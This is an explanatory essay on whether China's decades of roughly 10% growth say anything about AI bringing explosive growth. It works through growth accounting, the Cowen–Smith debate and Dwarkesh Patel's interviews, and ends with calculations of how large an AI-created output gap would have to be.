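# Tyler Cowen's catch-up growth objection: does China's boom show that AI could bring explosive growth?

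## China's boom and what economists mean by catch-up growth

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for decades. Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring explosive growth, meaning growth far above the modern norm of about 2% a year, cite China as a sign that such speeds are possible. The catch-up growth objection is that China was poor and could adopt existing technology, so its boom is no guide to how fast AI could advance the technology of the richest countries. People usually link the objection to the economist Tyler Cowen, who discussed China's growth with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a conversation published in January 2025. Cowen had written about the boom a decade earlier, and his views then were more complicated than the objection.

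Economists measure an economy's size by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. GDP per head, which is GDP divided by population, is the usual rough measure of how rich a country is. By the World Bank's count, China's GDP has grown by more than 9% a year on average since 1978, when its market reforms began. Xiaodong Zhu's *Understanding China's Growth* (2012) puts China's GDP per head in 1978 at one-fortieth of the American level and one-tenth of Brazil's. Growth has since slowed, to 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

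The distinction behind Cowen's objection is standard in economics teaching, and the textbook he wrote with Alex Tabarrok introduces it with China as the example. In 2010 China's GDP per head grew by nearly 10% and that of the United States by 2.2%, although the United States had better courts, more honest government and freer markets. Cowen and Tabarrok explain that the two countries were growing in different ways. The United States is at the technological frontier, meaning that it uses the most productive methods available, so it can grow only by finding new ideas. They call this "cutting-edge" growth, and it is also known as frontier growth. A poor country can instead adopt ideas that richer countries have already worked out, which is much easier, just as learning calculus is easier than inventing it.

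Their formal definition of catching-up growth covers only the accumulation of capital, but their explanation also includes the adoption of "some simple ideas that massively improve productivity". These are separate mechanisms, and economists have argued for years about how much each contributed to China's boom.

### Building capital and adopting known methods

Capital here means machines, buildings, roads and other things people make in order to produce more. The standard account of how it drives growth is the Solow model, named after the economist Robert Solow. Its main assumption is diminishing returns. A farm's first tractor is very useful, the second is less so, and the third is used only when one of the others breaks down.

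The Macmillan textbook gives a numerical example. Suppose output is the square root of the capital stock, people invest 30% of output, and 2% of capital wears out each year. With 100 units of capital, the economy produces 10 units of output and invests 3, while 2 units of capital wear out, so the stock grows by 1%. With only 25 units, it produces 5, invests 1.5 and loses 0.5, so the stock grows by 4%. At 225 units, investment and wear are both 4.5 and growth stops, which the textbook calls the steady state. A country far below its steady state therefore grows fast and then slows down, even if nobody has made a mistake. This happened in Germany and Japan after the Second World War destroyed much of their capital. Germany's GDP per head grew by 6.6% a year in the 1950s and 1.9% in the 1980s, and Japan's grew by 6.8% and 3.4%.

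Adopting known methods works differently, because it raises the output that an economy gets from the capital and workers it already has. Economists track this through total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Growth accounting splits an economy's growth between the two sources:

growth of output per worker = growth of TFP + θ × growth of capital per worker

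Theta (θ) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists usually estimate it from capital owners' share of national income.

Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2026), in *The Neoclassical Growth of China*, report that China's GDP per head grew by 7.68% a year from 1978 to 2023. A rise in the share of people with jobs contributed 0.27 points, and growth in output per worker contributed the other 7.41. Their data imply that capital per worker grew by about 8.7% a year. They set θ at 0.5 for China, so capital contributed half of that rate, or about 4.36 points, and TFP contributed the remaining 3.05. By this calculation, capital produced about 57% of the growth in GDP per head and TFP about 40%.

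### Cowen and Noah Smith in 2015

Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Is Chinese economic growth Solow catch-up growth?* (2015) questioned whether catch-up was enough to explain China's growth. Many people thought it obvious that China had grown by applying technology that others had already introduced, but Cowen asked how many other economies had grown at about ten percent for so long. He wondered about a "secret ingredient". His candidates included increasing returns to scale (bigger operations being more productive), Chinese employers' ability to assemble large teams of engineers quickly, and a system of government that steered even corruption towards building infrastructure. He thought it reasonable to attribute two to three percentage points of the yearly growth to innovation and increasing returns. He added that most of those innovations were useful only at China's level of development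 at the time and were worth less to the West.

He also had a doubt about the concept of catch-up growth. Poor countries differ enormously in how well they absorb foreign technology, so there seems to be no natural rate at which it reaches them. If each country has to invent its own way of adopting and spreading foreign ideas, then catching up is itself a kind of innovation, and the term is "not entirely well-defined".

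The economist Noah Smith replied within the month, in the Noahpinion post *How China got rich* (2015). Smith argued that Cowen had overlooked the plainest explanation. Copying innovations from the frontier is one kind of catch-up, but catch-up in Solow's sense is just saving money and building capital, which accounted for about two-thirds of China's growth in a standard decomposition. China had many more roads, trucks and machine tools per person than in 1980, so explaining the rise in output required no cultural secret. If any Asian country had such a secret, Smith suggested, Japan was a better candidate, since productivity had probably contributed more to its rise.

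Cowen answered in the comments that two-thirds was close to his own figure, since he too attributed only two to three of the ten points to something else. Smith pointed out in his rejoinder that his two-thirds covers capital alone, while Cowen's remaining seven or eight points cover both kinds of ordinary catch-up, including copying. Cowen's better reply was that saving does not guarantee useful capital. Many countries have accumulated capital without moving towards the frontier as China did, and China's exports were unusually sophisticated for so poor a country. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate new capital from the new ideas built into it. When another reader objected that building capital and importing technology always go together, Smith said that knowing a better way to build roads is different from building a lot of roads.

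### Was China's growth unusual?

In their 2026 paper, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer Cowen's question about other economies fairly directly by comparing the growth of China, Japan, Taiwan and Korea from the same starting income. They used Japan's income per head in 1950, about $3,100 in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Taiwan reached that level in 1961, Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. China's path from there looks much like the others. After almost thirty years, China, Japan and Taiwan had nearly the same income per head, with Korea somewhat ahead. China's record is less impressive than the others when measured against American income, because China started later, when the frontier was further away and there was more to catch up with. The comparison leaves out the years from 1978 to 1995, so it cannot show whether the first half of China's boom was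 typical.

The paper uses a Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model for the whole period, in which China's income per head rose from 2.6% of the American level to 30%. The main difference from Solow's model is that households choose how much to save, weighing consumption now against consumption later. The model has two countries, with American technology as the frontier, improving by 1.12% a year. China's technology is a fraction of the American level, and that fraction rises over time. The model has no trade, banks, industrial policy or separate farm sector.

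Given the measured path of Chinese TFP, the model closely follows China's income per head from 1978 to 2023. The fit is close partly because the authors chose the starting capital stock to match income in 1978 and picked the base year for their TFP series to make the fit as good as possible. The larger limitation is that they take the rise in TFP from the data and say they are agnostic about what caused it. Once you know how fast China's productivity was catching up, ordinary saving and investment account for the rest of the boom, so Cowen's secret ingredient, if there was one, must have worked through TFP.

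Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect China's TFP, which was 44% of the American level in 2023, to gain only one more point, following the later path of its neighbours. Japan's TFP stopped gaining on America's and is now at about 55% of its level, while Korea's stalled a little below two-thirds and Taiwan's at 81%. With a shrinking population as well, China's total output would be growing more slowly than America's by 2034, and its income per head would reach only 38% of the American level by 2100. These numbers are sensitive to assumptions. A 2023 version of the paper had China's growth falling below America's in 2043 and its income per head ending at 44%. If China's TFP instead climbs towards 70% of the American level, as the average of the three neighbours did, those figures become 2055 and 72% in the 2026 model. The slowdown is a much safer prediction than its date. With the population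 falling as the United Nations projects for the long run, 3% growth in total income would require TFP to grow by 4.7% a year. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call that a very high bar, though not inconceivable given advances in AI.

### Why the same figures can credit capital or productivity

According to an appendix to the paper, TFP accounts for 80% of the growth in China's income per head, which seems to contradict Smith. The 80% figure comes from the same data as the 40% worked out above.

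The difference lies in how one treats capital that people built because productivity had risen. Suppose TFP rises by 10% and nothing else changes. Output immediately rises by 10%. If people keep investing the same share of their income, investment also rises by 10%, so the capital stock grows and raises output further. With θ at 0.5, output and capital both end up about 21% higher. The usual formula attributes roughly half of the gain in output to capital, although the rise in TFP caused all of it.

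The appendix uses another version of the formula, which counts capital as a source of growth only when it grows faster than output. China's ratio of capital to output rose by 1.30% a year, so capital contributed 1.30 points, or 17% of the total. TFP's contribution doubles from 3.05 to 6.10 points because it now includes the capital growth that TFP induced. Both versions are valid, but Smith's describes what China built, while the appendix's comes closer to describing why building it was worthwhile.

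Zhu (2024), in *China's Productivity Challenge*, tested this with a simulation based on the Solow model. GDP grew by 9.5% a year between 1990 and 2007. If TFP had stayed at its 1990 level while investment rose as it did, growth would have been only 3.5%. If investment had stayed at its 1990 share of GDP while TFP grew as it did, growth would still have been 8.5%. This is strong evidence that high investment alone could not have produced the boom, but the result depends on how Zhu measures investment. Fang and Meyer (2025), in *The Arc of the Chinese Economy*, call the method "possibly controversial". Zhu values both investment and GDP in 1978 prices, which puts investment at 25% of GDP in the early 2000s, compared with the usual figure of about 40%.

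Estimates of TFP growth also vary. The economist Michael Zheng Song, whose work Fang and Meyer summarise, credits productivity with 30–40% of GDP growth before the 2008 financial crisis. Alwyn Young, whose study Marginal Revolution discusses in *How fast did China grow?* (2004), corrected the official statistics and found TFP growth of only 1.4% a year outside farming. Young thought growth came mainly from more people working, better schooling and the move out of agriculture.

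### How much of it was copying?

TFP is a residual, so it includes foreign technology along with anything else that made China produce more from the same inputs. Copying mattered. Zhu cites Chang-Tai Hsieh and Pete Klenow, who found that between 1991 and 2016 most technological change in China consisted of improving products first created in advanced economies, while in the United States it consisted mostly of creating new ones. Huawei began in 1987 as a sales agent for a Hong Kong company's telephone switchboards, and started making its own after the supplier dropped it. The crane maker ZPMC reverse-engineered foreign port machinery, but it also thought of delivering its cranes fully assembled, which no competitor did. By 2008 it had 70% of the world market. ZPMC is a fair example of what Cowen may have meant by his two to three points.

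Much of the productivity growth, though, came from China's own reforms rather than from copying other countries. At the end of 1978, some villagers in Anhui and Sichuan secretly and illegally gave up collective farming and let households work their own plots. Provincial leaders tolerated it, and by the end of 1981 some 45% of China's villages had done the same. Farm TFP grew by 5.62% a year between 1978 and 1984, and studies that Zhu cites attribute most of this to the change. Later reforms also raised productivity. Between 2000 and 2005, lower barriers to trade between Chinese provinces added about 2% a year to productivity, more than twice the direct effect of freer foreign trade. The sale or closure of weak state firms accounted for about a fifth of TFP growth from 1998 to 2007. Although these reforms removed obstacles that China had created itself, the growth still counts as catch-up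 because it came from closing the gap between what China was producing and what existing methods allowed.

The move out of farming added to this. Brandt, Hsieh and Zhu (2008), in *Growth and Structural Transformation in China*, found that output per worker grew by 6.75% a year in agriculture and 4.65% outside it between 1978 and 2004, but by 6.96% in the economy as a whole. Output per worker could grow faster overall than in either sector only because workers were leaving agriculture, where each produced much less. Zhu estimates that better farming and this movement together added 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth from 1978 to 2007, with most of the contribution coming in the first decade.

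High investment built the factories those workers moved into. China invested somewhat more of its output than Japan, Korea or Taiwan had at the same stage, but it did not grow faster as a result. After 2008 the return on Chinese capital fell well below that of its neighbours. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fixed investment in their model at 44% of output, China's actual rate in 2009, the model no longer matched the country's income and instead predicted a richer China.

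## How China entered the argument about AI, 2023 to early 2025

China came up in the debate about AI and growth well before Cowen and Patel discussed it. In June 2023 the magazine Asterisk ran *The Great Inflection?*, an exchange between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They discussed whether explosive growth would follow from AI far beyond the systems of the time, able to do most or all of what people do, from running companies to designing experiments. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the yearly growth rate of the past century, lasting for at least a decade.

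Income per head grew by roughly 2% a year in the twentieth century, so Clancy took the definition to mean about 20% a year. Ten years at that rate would equal some ninety years of ordinary growth. Besiroglu thought the chance of explosive growth was 65% if AI of this kind arrived. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, depending on his mood, with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range.

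### East Asia as a precedent

Clancy first worried that economists' models are unreliable so far outside the experience they were built on. Besiroglu answered that history makes very fast growth less strange than it sounds. He said growth had probably sped up when people began farming, and had certainly done so in the Industrial Revolution. Double-digit growth had also happened many times in East Asia, and he named China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Besiroglu himself called this "catch-up growth", so he already recognized the distinction that people would later raise against the comparison.

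His claim was also modest. He said the Asian booms help to rule out "very low priors". A prior is the probability you give something before you look at the particular arguments for it. People would therefore have to examine the case for 20% growth instead of dismissing it as absurd.

China's boom refutes the claim that no large economy can grow by 10% a year for long, so it matters to anyone who gives explosive growth a low prior for that reason. It is irrelevant if their prior is low because no leading economy has ever grown much faster than 2% a year for long. Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth also requires twice China's growth rate, and he had the output of the whole world in mind.

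Clancy accepted that the precedents gave some reason to think rapid growth could happen again. But he noted that people do not usually attribute any of them to "a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy". This objection is separate from the point that China was poor. China's record shows that an economy can grow 10% a year once something triggers that growth, but Clancy doubted that abundant intelligence would trigger it. He added that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers had each transformed daily life while American growth stayed at about 2% throughout.

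China did not come up again. Most of the remaining debate was about bottlenecks, meaning inputs or steps that stay slow and limit the gain from speeding up the others. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as the time crops take to grow, clinical trials for new drugs, and planning permission for builders. He thought no single one would prevent explosive growth, but together they probably would. Besiroglu replied that investors would direct their money at whatever was holding the economy back, and that companies could run many slow experiments side by side. He ended by calling anything from 25% to 75% a sensible estimate.

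### What Patel and Cowen said

Patel interviewed Cowen at Progress Conference 2024, a meeting in Berkeley for people interested in what drives economic and technological progress, and published the interview, *Tyler Cowen*, on 9 January 2025. The part about China lasts little more than a minute. Patel began by asking why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more, and for eleven minutes Cowen answered with one bottleneck after another. Patel then asked what, specifically, the bottlenecks were.

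Cowen said "Humans," pointed to the audience and added, "Here they are." He expected much more opposition as AI began to change what the world looks like, mostly from ordinary people who had raised their children for a different kind of life. He predicted a "massive fight" and did not claim to know who would win.

China had decades of 10% growth after its leader Deng Xiaoping began market reforms, and Patel said that this was "just because you can do some sort of catch up". He then asked, "Where were the bottlenecks when Deng Xiaoping took over?"

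Cowen first answered that China was in a mess. He said it was "just a middle-income country" that had struggled to match Mexico's income per head and was now perhaps a little ahead. He called it the least successful Chinese society, partly because of its size, and said its elites feared what the median voter would do to them in a democracy. By size he meant the political difficulty of running so large a country. In 2015 he had listed the advantages of large-scale production among the possible reasons for China's success.

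Patel pointed out that none of this explained the boom. He was asking about the decades of 10% growth, with 15% in some years, not China's current problems. Cowen replied, "Well, starting from a per capita income of like $200 per head," and gave no other explanation for China's fast growth. Arithmetic gives his point some support, since an income of $200 that grows by 10% a year for thirty years is still only about $3,500.

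Patel's next line is garbled in the published transcript, which refers to "ancestors" who are going to be as poor as the Chinese were thirty years ago. He probably meant that people in a much richer future will see us as we now see the Chinese of that time. If so, he was suggesting that today's rich countries are also near the beginning of a large rise in wealth. Cowen did not respond to this. He said that the Industrial Revolution was perhaps the most important event in human history and that growth during it was typically about 1.5% a year. He argued that compounding mattered most, and he did not think that even a great deal more intelligence would change that.

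Patel used the phrase "catch up", and Cowen gave the $200 figure. Neither said that China had copied existing technology whereas AI would have to invent new technology. That argument is a reasonable reconstruction, since it follows Cowen's textbook, but it is simpler than his view in 2015.

### The objection as an argument

Written out in full, the reconstructed objection has three premises:

1. China grew by about 10% a year because it was far behind, and could build up capital and adopt methods that richer countries already used.
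2. The leading economies already have the capital and the methods, so they can grow that fast only by finding new ones.
3. The speed at which a country catches up is no guide to the speed at which anyone can find new methods.

The conclusion is that China's boom is no evidence about how fast AI could make the leading economies grow.

The history of the boom supports the first premise, provided that catching up includes domestic reform. The second premise is roughly right, though Cowen describes large parts of the American economy as highly inefficient, so even the richest country does not use the best methods everywhere. The third is the most questionable, because some limits on growth, such as how quickly people can put up buildings or change jobs, apply wherever the ideas come from.

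Even if all three premises are true, the argument only removes one piece of evidence for explosive growth. To conclude that AI cannot bring such growth, you would also need to show that an economy can grow so fast only by catching up. China's boom cannot show that, just as one person's inheriting a fortune cannot show that nobody gets rich by working.

Economists can expect slower growth without claiming that explosive growth is impossible in theory. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that nothing in standard growth theory rules out growth above 10%, and that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, because too many conditions would have to hold at once.

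The objection also doesn't apply to those who mention China only to convey how fast a growth rate is. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares the "extreme" scenario of the AI company Anthropic, with growth of 15.4% a year, to the growth that took China from poverty to high technology in a quarter of a century. The comparison overstates China's growth a little, but it would help readers grasp the 15.4% figure even if the scenario were impossible.

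### Does the low starting point answer Patel?

Cowen had told Patel that it is "very hard to get explosive economic growth for any reason", because when one input becomes plentiful, the others hold output back. Patel offered China as a place where the other inputs had not held output back very much. He was not saying that AI would make America grow like China. China's boom fell short of Patel's own 20% threshold for explosive growth, but it was several times faster than anything Cowen was prepared to forecast.

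The answer to his question about Deng is that the bottlenecks were the collective farms, internal trade barriers and weak state firms that China's reforms went on to tackle. This helps Patel's argument, because human obstacles sometimes disappear quickly, as collective farming did.

China's example also helps Cowen's case. Foreign methods had been available for decades while the country stayed poor, so knowing how to do better was not enough. Earlier in the conversation, he made the same point about sub-Saharan Africa, much of which lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to provide it "is not scarce".

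The $200 figure explains why removing obstacles raised growth so much in China. Each time an obstacle was removed, China could use machines that already worked, adopt designs that others had tested and sell to foreign customers who were ready to buy. A leading economy that removes an obstacle may still have to work out what to do next. This is a good reason not to infer the growth AI is likely to bring from China's growth rate.

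But the catch-up objection does not establish the general claim that bottlenecks keep growth slow. If bottlenecks bind less when a country is poor, their effect depends on circumstances, and anyone who expects them to hold back a rich country with advanced AI has to show why they would bind tightly there. China's low starting point also doesn't explain away all of its physical growth. High percentage growth is easier from a small stock of capital, but China still had to build the roads and factories, even when it could copy the designs.

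Cowen's figure for growth during the Industrial Revolution, 1.5%, is in one way better evidence than China, because Britain was at the frontier and had nobody to copy. The figure supports Cowen because it is slow by the standards of this debate, but it also supports Patel because it was a great acceleration from what came before. Patel had already asked what Cowen would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever rise tenfold or a hundredfold. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time.

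### Cowen's other reasons for expecting slow growth

On 3 February 2025 Cowen set out his whole case on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), mentions neither China nor catch-up growth, so his forecast does not depend on the objection that people associate with him.

Cowen begins with cost disease, an idea of the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but barbers earn far more, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has risen. Haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. In the conversation, Cowen guessed that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits already make up half of the American economy, and that replacing the organisations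 that fail to use AI would take perhaps thirty years. If that half kept growing by 2% a year, the other half would have to grow by 38% for the whole economy to grow by 20%.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. He was right that if AI can do the barber's job, the barber's wage no longer limits growth. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general principle. Adding much more intelligence to an economy, and nothing else, lowers the value of each further bit of intelligence and raises the value of whatever is still scarce. He was still making this argument in July 2025, when Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quoted him on energy, regulation, data, "human stupidity" and sluggish institutions. The principle is sound, but getting a growth rate from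 it requires knowing how badly the economy needs the scarce inputs and how quickly their supply can grow, and Cowen estimates neither.

Cowen's examples are more persuasive. He argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes how fast the FDA can approve them. He also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest performer sets the level of the whole team. When people and AI work together, he argues, the person will soon be the weakest performer, and much of the extra intelligence will be wasted. Cowen adds that a higher IQ raises people's wages only modestly. This is weaker evidence, because it measures what one person gains from being smarter, not what an economy gains from a vast number of additional workers.

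Cowen's case also relies on slow adoption. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says took up to forty years, but more slowly than its developers think. He believes AI researchers about what the technology will be able to do, and accuses most economists of failing to recognize it. But he wants to rely on people who study how quickly new technologies spread, and told Patel that AI researchers are "basically totally wrong" about that.

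He also points out that growth has been remarkably smooth. North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet its annual growth has rarely been far from 2%. Cowen admits that he cannot explain this, and he warns others who can't explain it not to forecast a rate very different from 2%. This record is a better rough guide to growth at the frontier than China's, though it depends on the starting date. Cowen told Patel that sustained growth began in England in the 1620s, at about 1% a year, and that there was almost none before then. Over a longer period, the smooth growth follows a large jump in the growth rate, as Besiroglu pointed out in 2023.

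Cowen also pointed to market prices. If investors expected incomes to soar, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates would rise. Cowen told Patel that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and in February he wrote that traders do know about advanced AI. These prices are evidence of what investors expected at the time, and anyone who thinks markets are well informed should give them some weight. But this evidence is not independent of the economists' scepticism, since many investors presumably share it.

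Cowen concludes from this that AI will raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, which he calls "very much a guess". In May 2026 he was still forecasting a rise from 2% to 2.5%, and he still gave the slow half of the economy as the reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

If Cowen's guess is right, the extra half point of annual growth would leave people between 16% and 22% richer after thirty or forty years than they would otherwise have been, about what China added in two years of its boom. That is hard to reconcile with his claim to Patel that it would "transform the entire world" over that time. He may be thinking of benefits that GDP measures badly, such as a drug that arrives ten years sooner.

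## The reply that AI would open a new gap to close

A country can catch up only if it produces much less than it could, as China did in 1978. The leading economies seem to have no such gap, but AI might open one. If capable AI workers became plentiful, the United States could be producing far less than it was able to, and might then grow as a poor country does when it catches up. Patel developed this reply in two interviews in 2025. It is the best answer to the catch-up objection, but it works only if rich countries absorb AI several times faster than China absorbed foreign methods, or if the gap is enormous.

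### A Shenzhen in the desert

In April 2025 Patel interviewed Besiroglu, who had left Epoch by then, and his colleague Ege Erdil. The two had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel disclosed that he had invested in it. Both expected AI to eventually bring growth of around 30% a year, though Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until about 2045.

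Patel imagined AI building a "Shenzhen of robot factories" in the desert, which would build more factories, with laboratories wherever AI needed to run experiments. The real Shenzhen, a southern Chinese city that became a manufacturing centre during the boom, relied on foreign customers and machinery. Erdil found Patel's scenario much more plausible than AI improving itself through software alone, but he saw two difficulties. Chipmakers draw materials and equipment from all over the world, so the desert city would have to duplicate a vast supply chain. AI developers had also trained their models on data that the whole economy had put on the internet over about thirty years, and they would probably need people to use AI widely to teach it new skills. Erdil thought the self-sustaining part of the economy could be much smaller than the world, but probably not as small as one city.

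Patel later asked whether China's boom was in principle the same thing. China had a lot of labour, which made each additional machine very productive. Erdil thought the two cases were only partly similar, because China had built capital and adopted technology without a huge increase in its labour force, whereas the number of AI workers would grow along with the capital. He estimated that output rises by about 0.6% when labour rises by 1%, and by about 0.3% when capital rises by 1%. On those figures, ten times as many workers with the same machines would produce about four times as much, and ten times as many of both would produce about eight times as much.

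Growth accounting supports Erdil, since the rising share of people with jobs added only 0.27 percentage points to China's yearly growth. But vast numbers of people also left farms for factories, which did give the modern part of China's economy many new workers, so Patel's comparison was better than Erdil allowed.

### Hong Kong, Shenzhen and the overhang

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel put a fuller version of this reply to Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Karpathy expected growth to stay at about 2%. He had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP and could not find them, because these technologies had spread so slowly that their effects blended into the trend.

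Patel answered that AI able to replace a person would itself be labour, as if the world had gained 10 billion people. He said nobody has to work out how to integrate a smart, experienced immigrant into the economy, because immigrants find jobs or start companies themselves. He cited "Hong Kong or Shenzhen or whatever" as places that had grown by more than 10% a year for decades. In his account, they had many capable people and little capital, and after an abrupt change those people were ready to use the resources available and catch up. He thought AI might be similar.

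In the Cowen interview, Patel had used catch-up to explain why China could grow so fast, but now he expected AI to start the same process. A rich country has plenty of capital for its present workforce, but if AI multiplied the workforce, capital would become scarce again and building more of it would earn very high returns.

Patel's figure for Hong Kong's growth is probably too high. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), puts its growth in income per head at 6.8% a year between 1960 and 1980. Total output grew faster because the population was growing too, and Patel may have meant the total.

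Karpathy objected that Patel was "presupposing some discrete jump" with no precedent in the statistics. Patel offered the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from 0.2% to 2%, and Karpathy wondered whether the early records were good enough to show it. The broad change is hard to doubt, since Lucas describes in later work how ordinary working people's incomes stayed between about $500 and $800 a year in modern American prices for centuries, and how the leading economies have grown at close to 2% since the nineteenth century.

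Patel added that no single invention had been crucial, and that he did not expect one from AI either. Karpathy restated Patel's idea as an "overhang" of cognitive work that a new technology unlocks. An overhang here is a stock of valuable work that people could get done at once if they had enough thinking to apply to it. Patel agreed with this summary, but Karpathy said he did not intuitively feel the argument himself.

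The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's position made little sense. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he argued that expecting no overhangs means believing that nobody has missed any major technological idea. He also argued that a design for cheap fusion power would break the 2% trend by itself, if people could build the plants in a reasonable time. The fusion argument depends heavily on that condition, but he is right that some overhang is likely. It is much harder to say how big it is and how fast anyone could work through it.

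### How big would the gap have to be?

A rough calculation helps here. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Economists often assume that an economy grows faster the further it is below the output it could attain:

extra growth = convergence rate × ln(attainable output ÷ actual output)

Extra growth is growth beyond the usual rate in leading economies, about 2% a year. The convergence rate is the share of the remaining gap that the economy closes each year. The formula measures the gap with the natural logarithm (ln), so an economy that could quadruple its output has twice the gap of one that could double it.

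According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, China's income per head rose from 2.6% of the American level in 1978 to 30% in 2023. If China could have attained the full American level, its log gap shrank from 3.65 (ln(1/0.026)) to 1.20 (ln(1/0.30)) over those 45 years, a convergence rate of about 2.5% a year (2.46% before rounding). At this rate, the leading economies would gain 8 points of growth, and so reach 10%, only if their attainable output were about 26 times what they produce today. That would put them nearly as far below their potential as China was below America in 1978, when the ratio was 38. With a convergence rate of 10% a year, a ratio of 2.2 would be enough.

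The estimate of China's convergence rate depends heavily on the income level the country is assumed to be approaching. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect China to reach only 38% of American income per head by 2100. If that was the most it could ever attain, its convergence rate has been 5.4%, and 10% growth would require an attainable level 4.4 times today's output, rather than 26 times. The table shows these multiples.

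| Convergence rate | For 10% growth | For 20% growth | For 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (China, if it could reach the American level) | 26 | 1,500 | 86,000 |
| 5.4% (China, if it could reach 38% of that level) | 4.4 | 28 | 180 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6 | 16 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

At the lower estimate of China's rate, growth could not reach 20%. Anyone who expects 20% growth from an overhang would have to think that AI would spread much faster than foreign methods spread through China.

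The new gap might close quickly. Erdil pointed out that companies already know how to take on new people, and that recruits become useful within about six months even in difficult jobs. Companies would not need to reorganise before using AI that could fully stand in for a person, whereas he thought they did need to for the AI of early 2025. Even if it takes thirty years to replace organisations that fail to use AI, as Cowen suggested, the convergence rate could still be fairly high. An economy converging at 10% a year closes 95% of the gap in thirty years, while one converging at 2.5% closes only about half.

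Erdil's exponents, 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, give an estimate of how many AI workers it would take to open a gap of the required size. If people build capital until it has grown as much as output, each 1% of extra labour raises output by 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86%. A 2.2-fold rise in attainable output would then take 2.5 times today's workforce, and a 26-fold rise would take 44 times. The American workforce is about 164 million, so the United States would need roughly 250 million AI workers for the smaller gap and 7 billion for the larger. Patel told Karpathy that he imagined hundreds of millions or billions of AI workers, so neither gap is absurd on his premise. But the calculation assumes that an AI worker can do any job, including physical ones.

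The AI workers would also need hardware. Besiroglu estimated that an H100, an AI chip costing about $30,000, performs roughly as much computation as a human brain, though he called the comparison unclear. At one chip per worker, 250 million workers would need $7.5 trillion of chips and 7 billion would need $210 trillion, about twice the world's yearly economic output. Besiroglu replied that a chip running software as capable as a brain could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would pay for itself within a year, so the stock of AI workers could double about once a year. This reasoning holds for the first few million workers. After that, wages might fall as AI workers multiplied, and the electricity supply would have to grow with them.

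If AI can do only digital work, the size of the gap depends on how much of the economy is digital work. Karpathy guessed 10 to 20%, but said he did not know the numbers. Mowshowitz asked an AI model and arrived at about 60% of tasks, after counting half of every mixed job as knowledge work. Even if the automated work cannot substitute for the rest, which is the worst case for growth, people whose jobs AI took could move into the remaining jobs, as Erdil noted. Automating 20% of the work would then allow output to rise to 1.25 times its original level, and automating 60% would allow it to rise to 2.5 times. With a convergence rate of 10%, automating 20% would add about 2 percentage points of growth, and automating 60% would add about 9. These estimates are generous because they assume that displaced workers can become competent at the remaining jobs, such as programmers becoming plumbers.

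### Does the gap have to open suddenly?

Karpathy's objection about a discrete jump is partly right, because AI opens a gap only if it raises attainable output faster than the economy can absorb the change.

Suppose attainable output rises 2.2-fold and the convergence rate is 10%. If the rise happens overnight, growth immediately increases by 8 percentage points. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the extra growth reaches about 5 points by the end of the decade. If it is spread over fifty years, the extra growth never exceeds 1.6 points. Patel's argument therefore doesn't require a single magical moment, but it does require most of the change to come within a decade or two.

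Karpathy expected it to be slow because of his years working on self-driving cars. He had an almost perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, and he told Patel in 2025 that the job was still far from done. Getting from 90% reliability to 99%, he said, takes as much work as getting to 90%, and so does each further nine. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. But Waymo went from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and Mowshowitz argued that something growing that fast can be invisible in GDP for years before it matters. Both could be right, since a technology can take decades to become good enough and then spread quickly.

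A gap that opens overnight gives only a temporary boost to growth. If an economy closes 10% of the gap each year, half of the gap is gone in about seven years, and the extra growth has halved too. The economy can keep growing by 10% a year only if its attainable output also keeps rising by 10% a year. Once it has adopted all the known methods, only new ideas can keep raising attainable output at that rate.

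### Where the comparison with China breaks down

China was catching up by adopting methods that already worked, and some of the work AI could do also relies on known methods. For example, plenty of useful software goes unwritten because programmers are expensive, and writing it would require no new discoveries.

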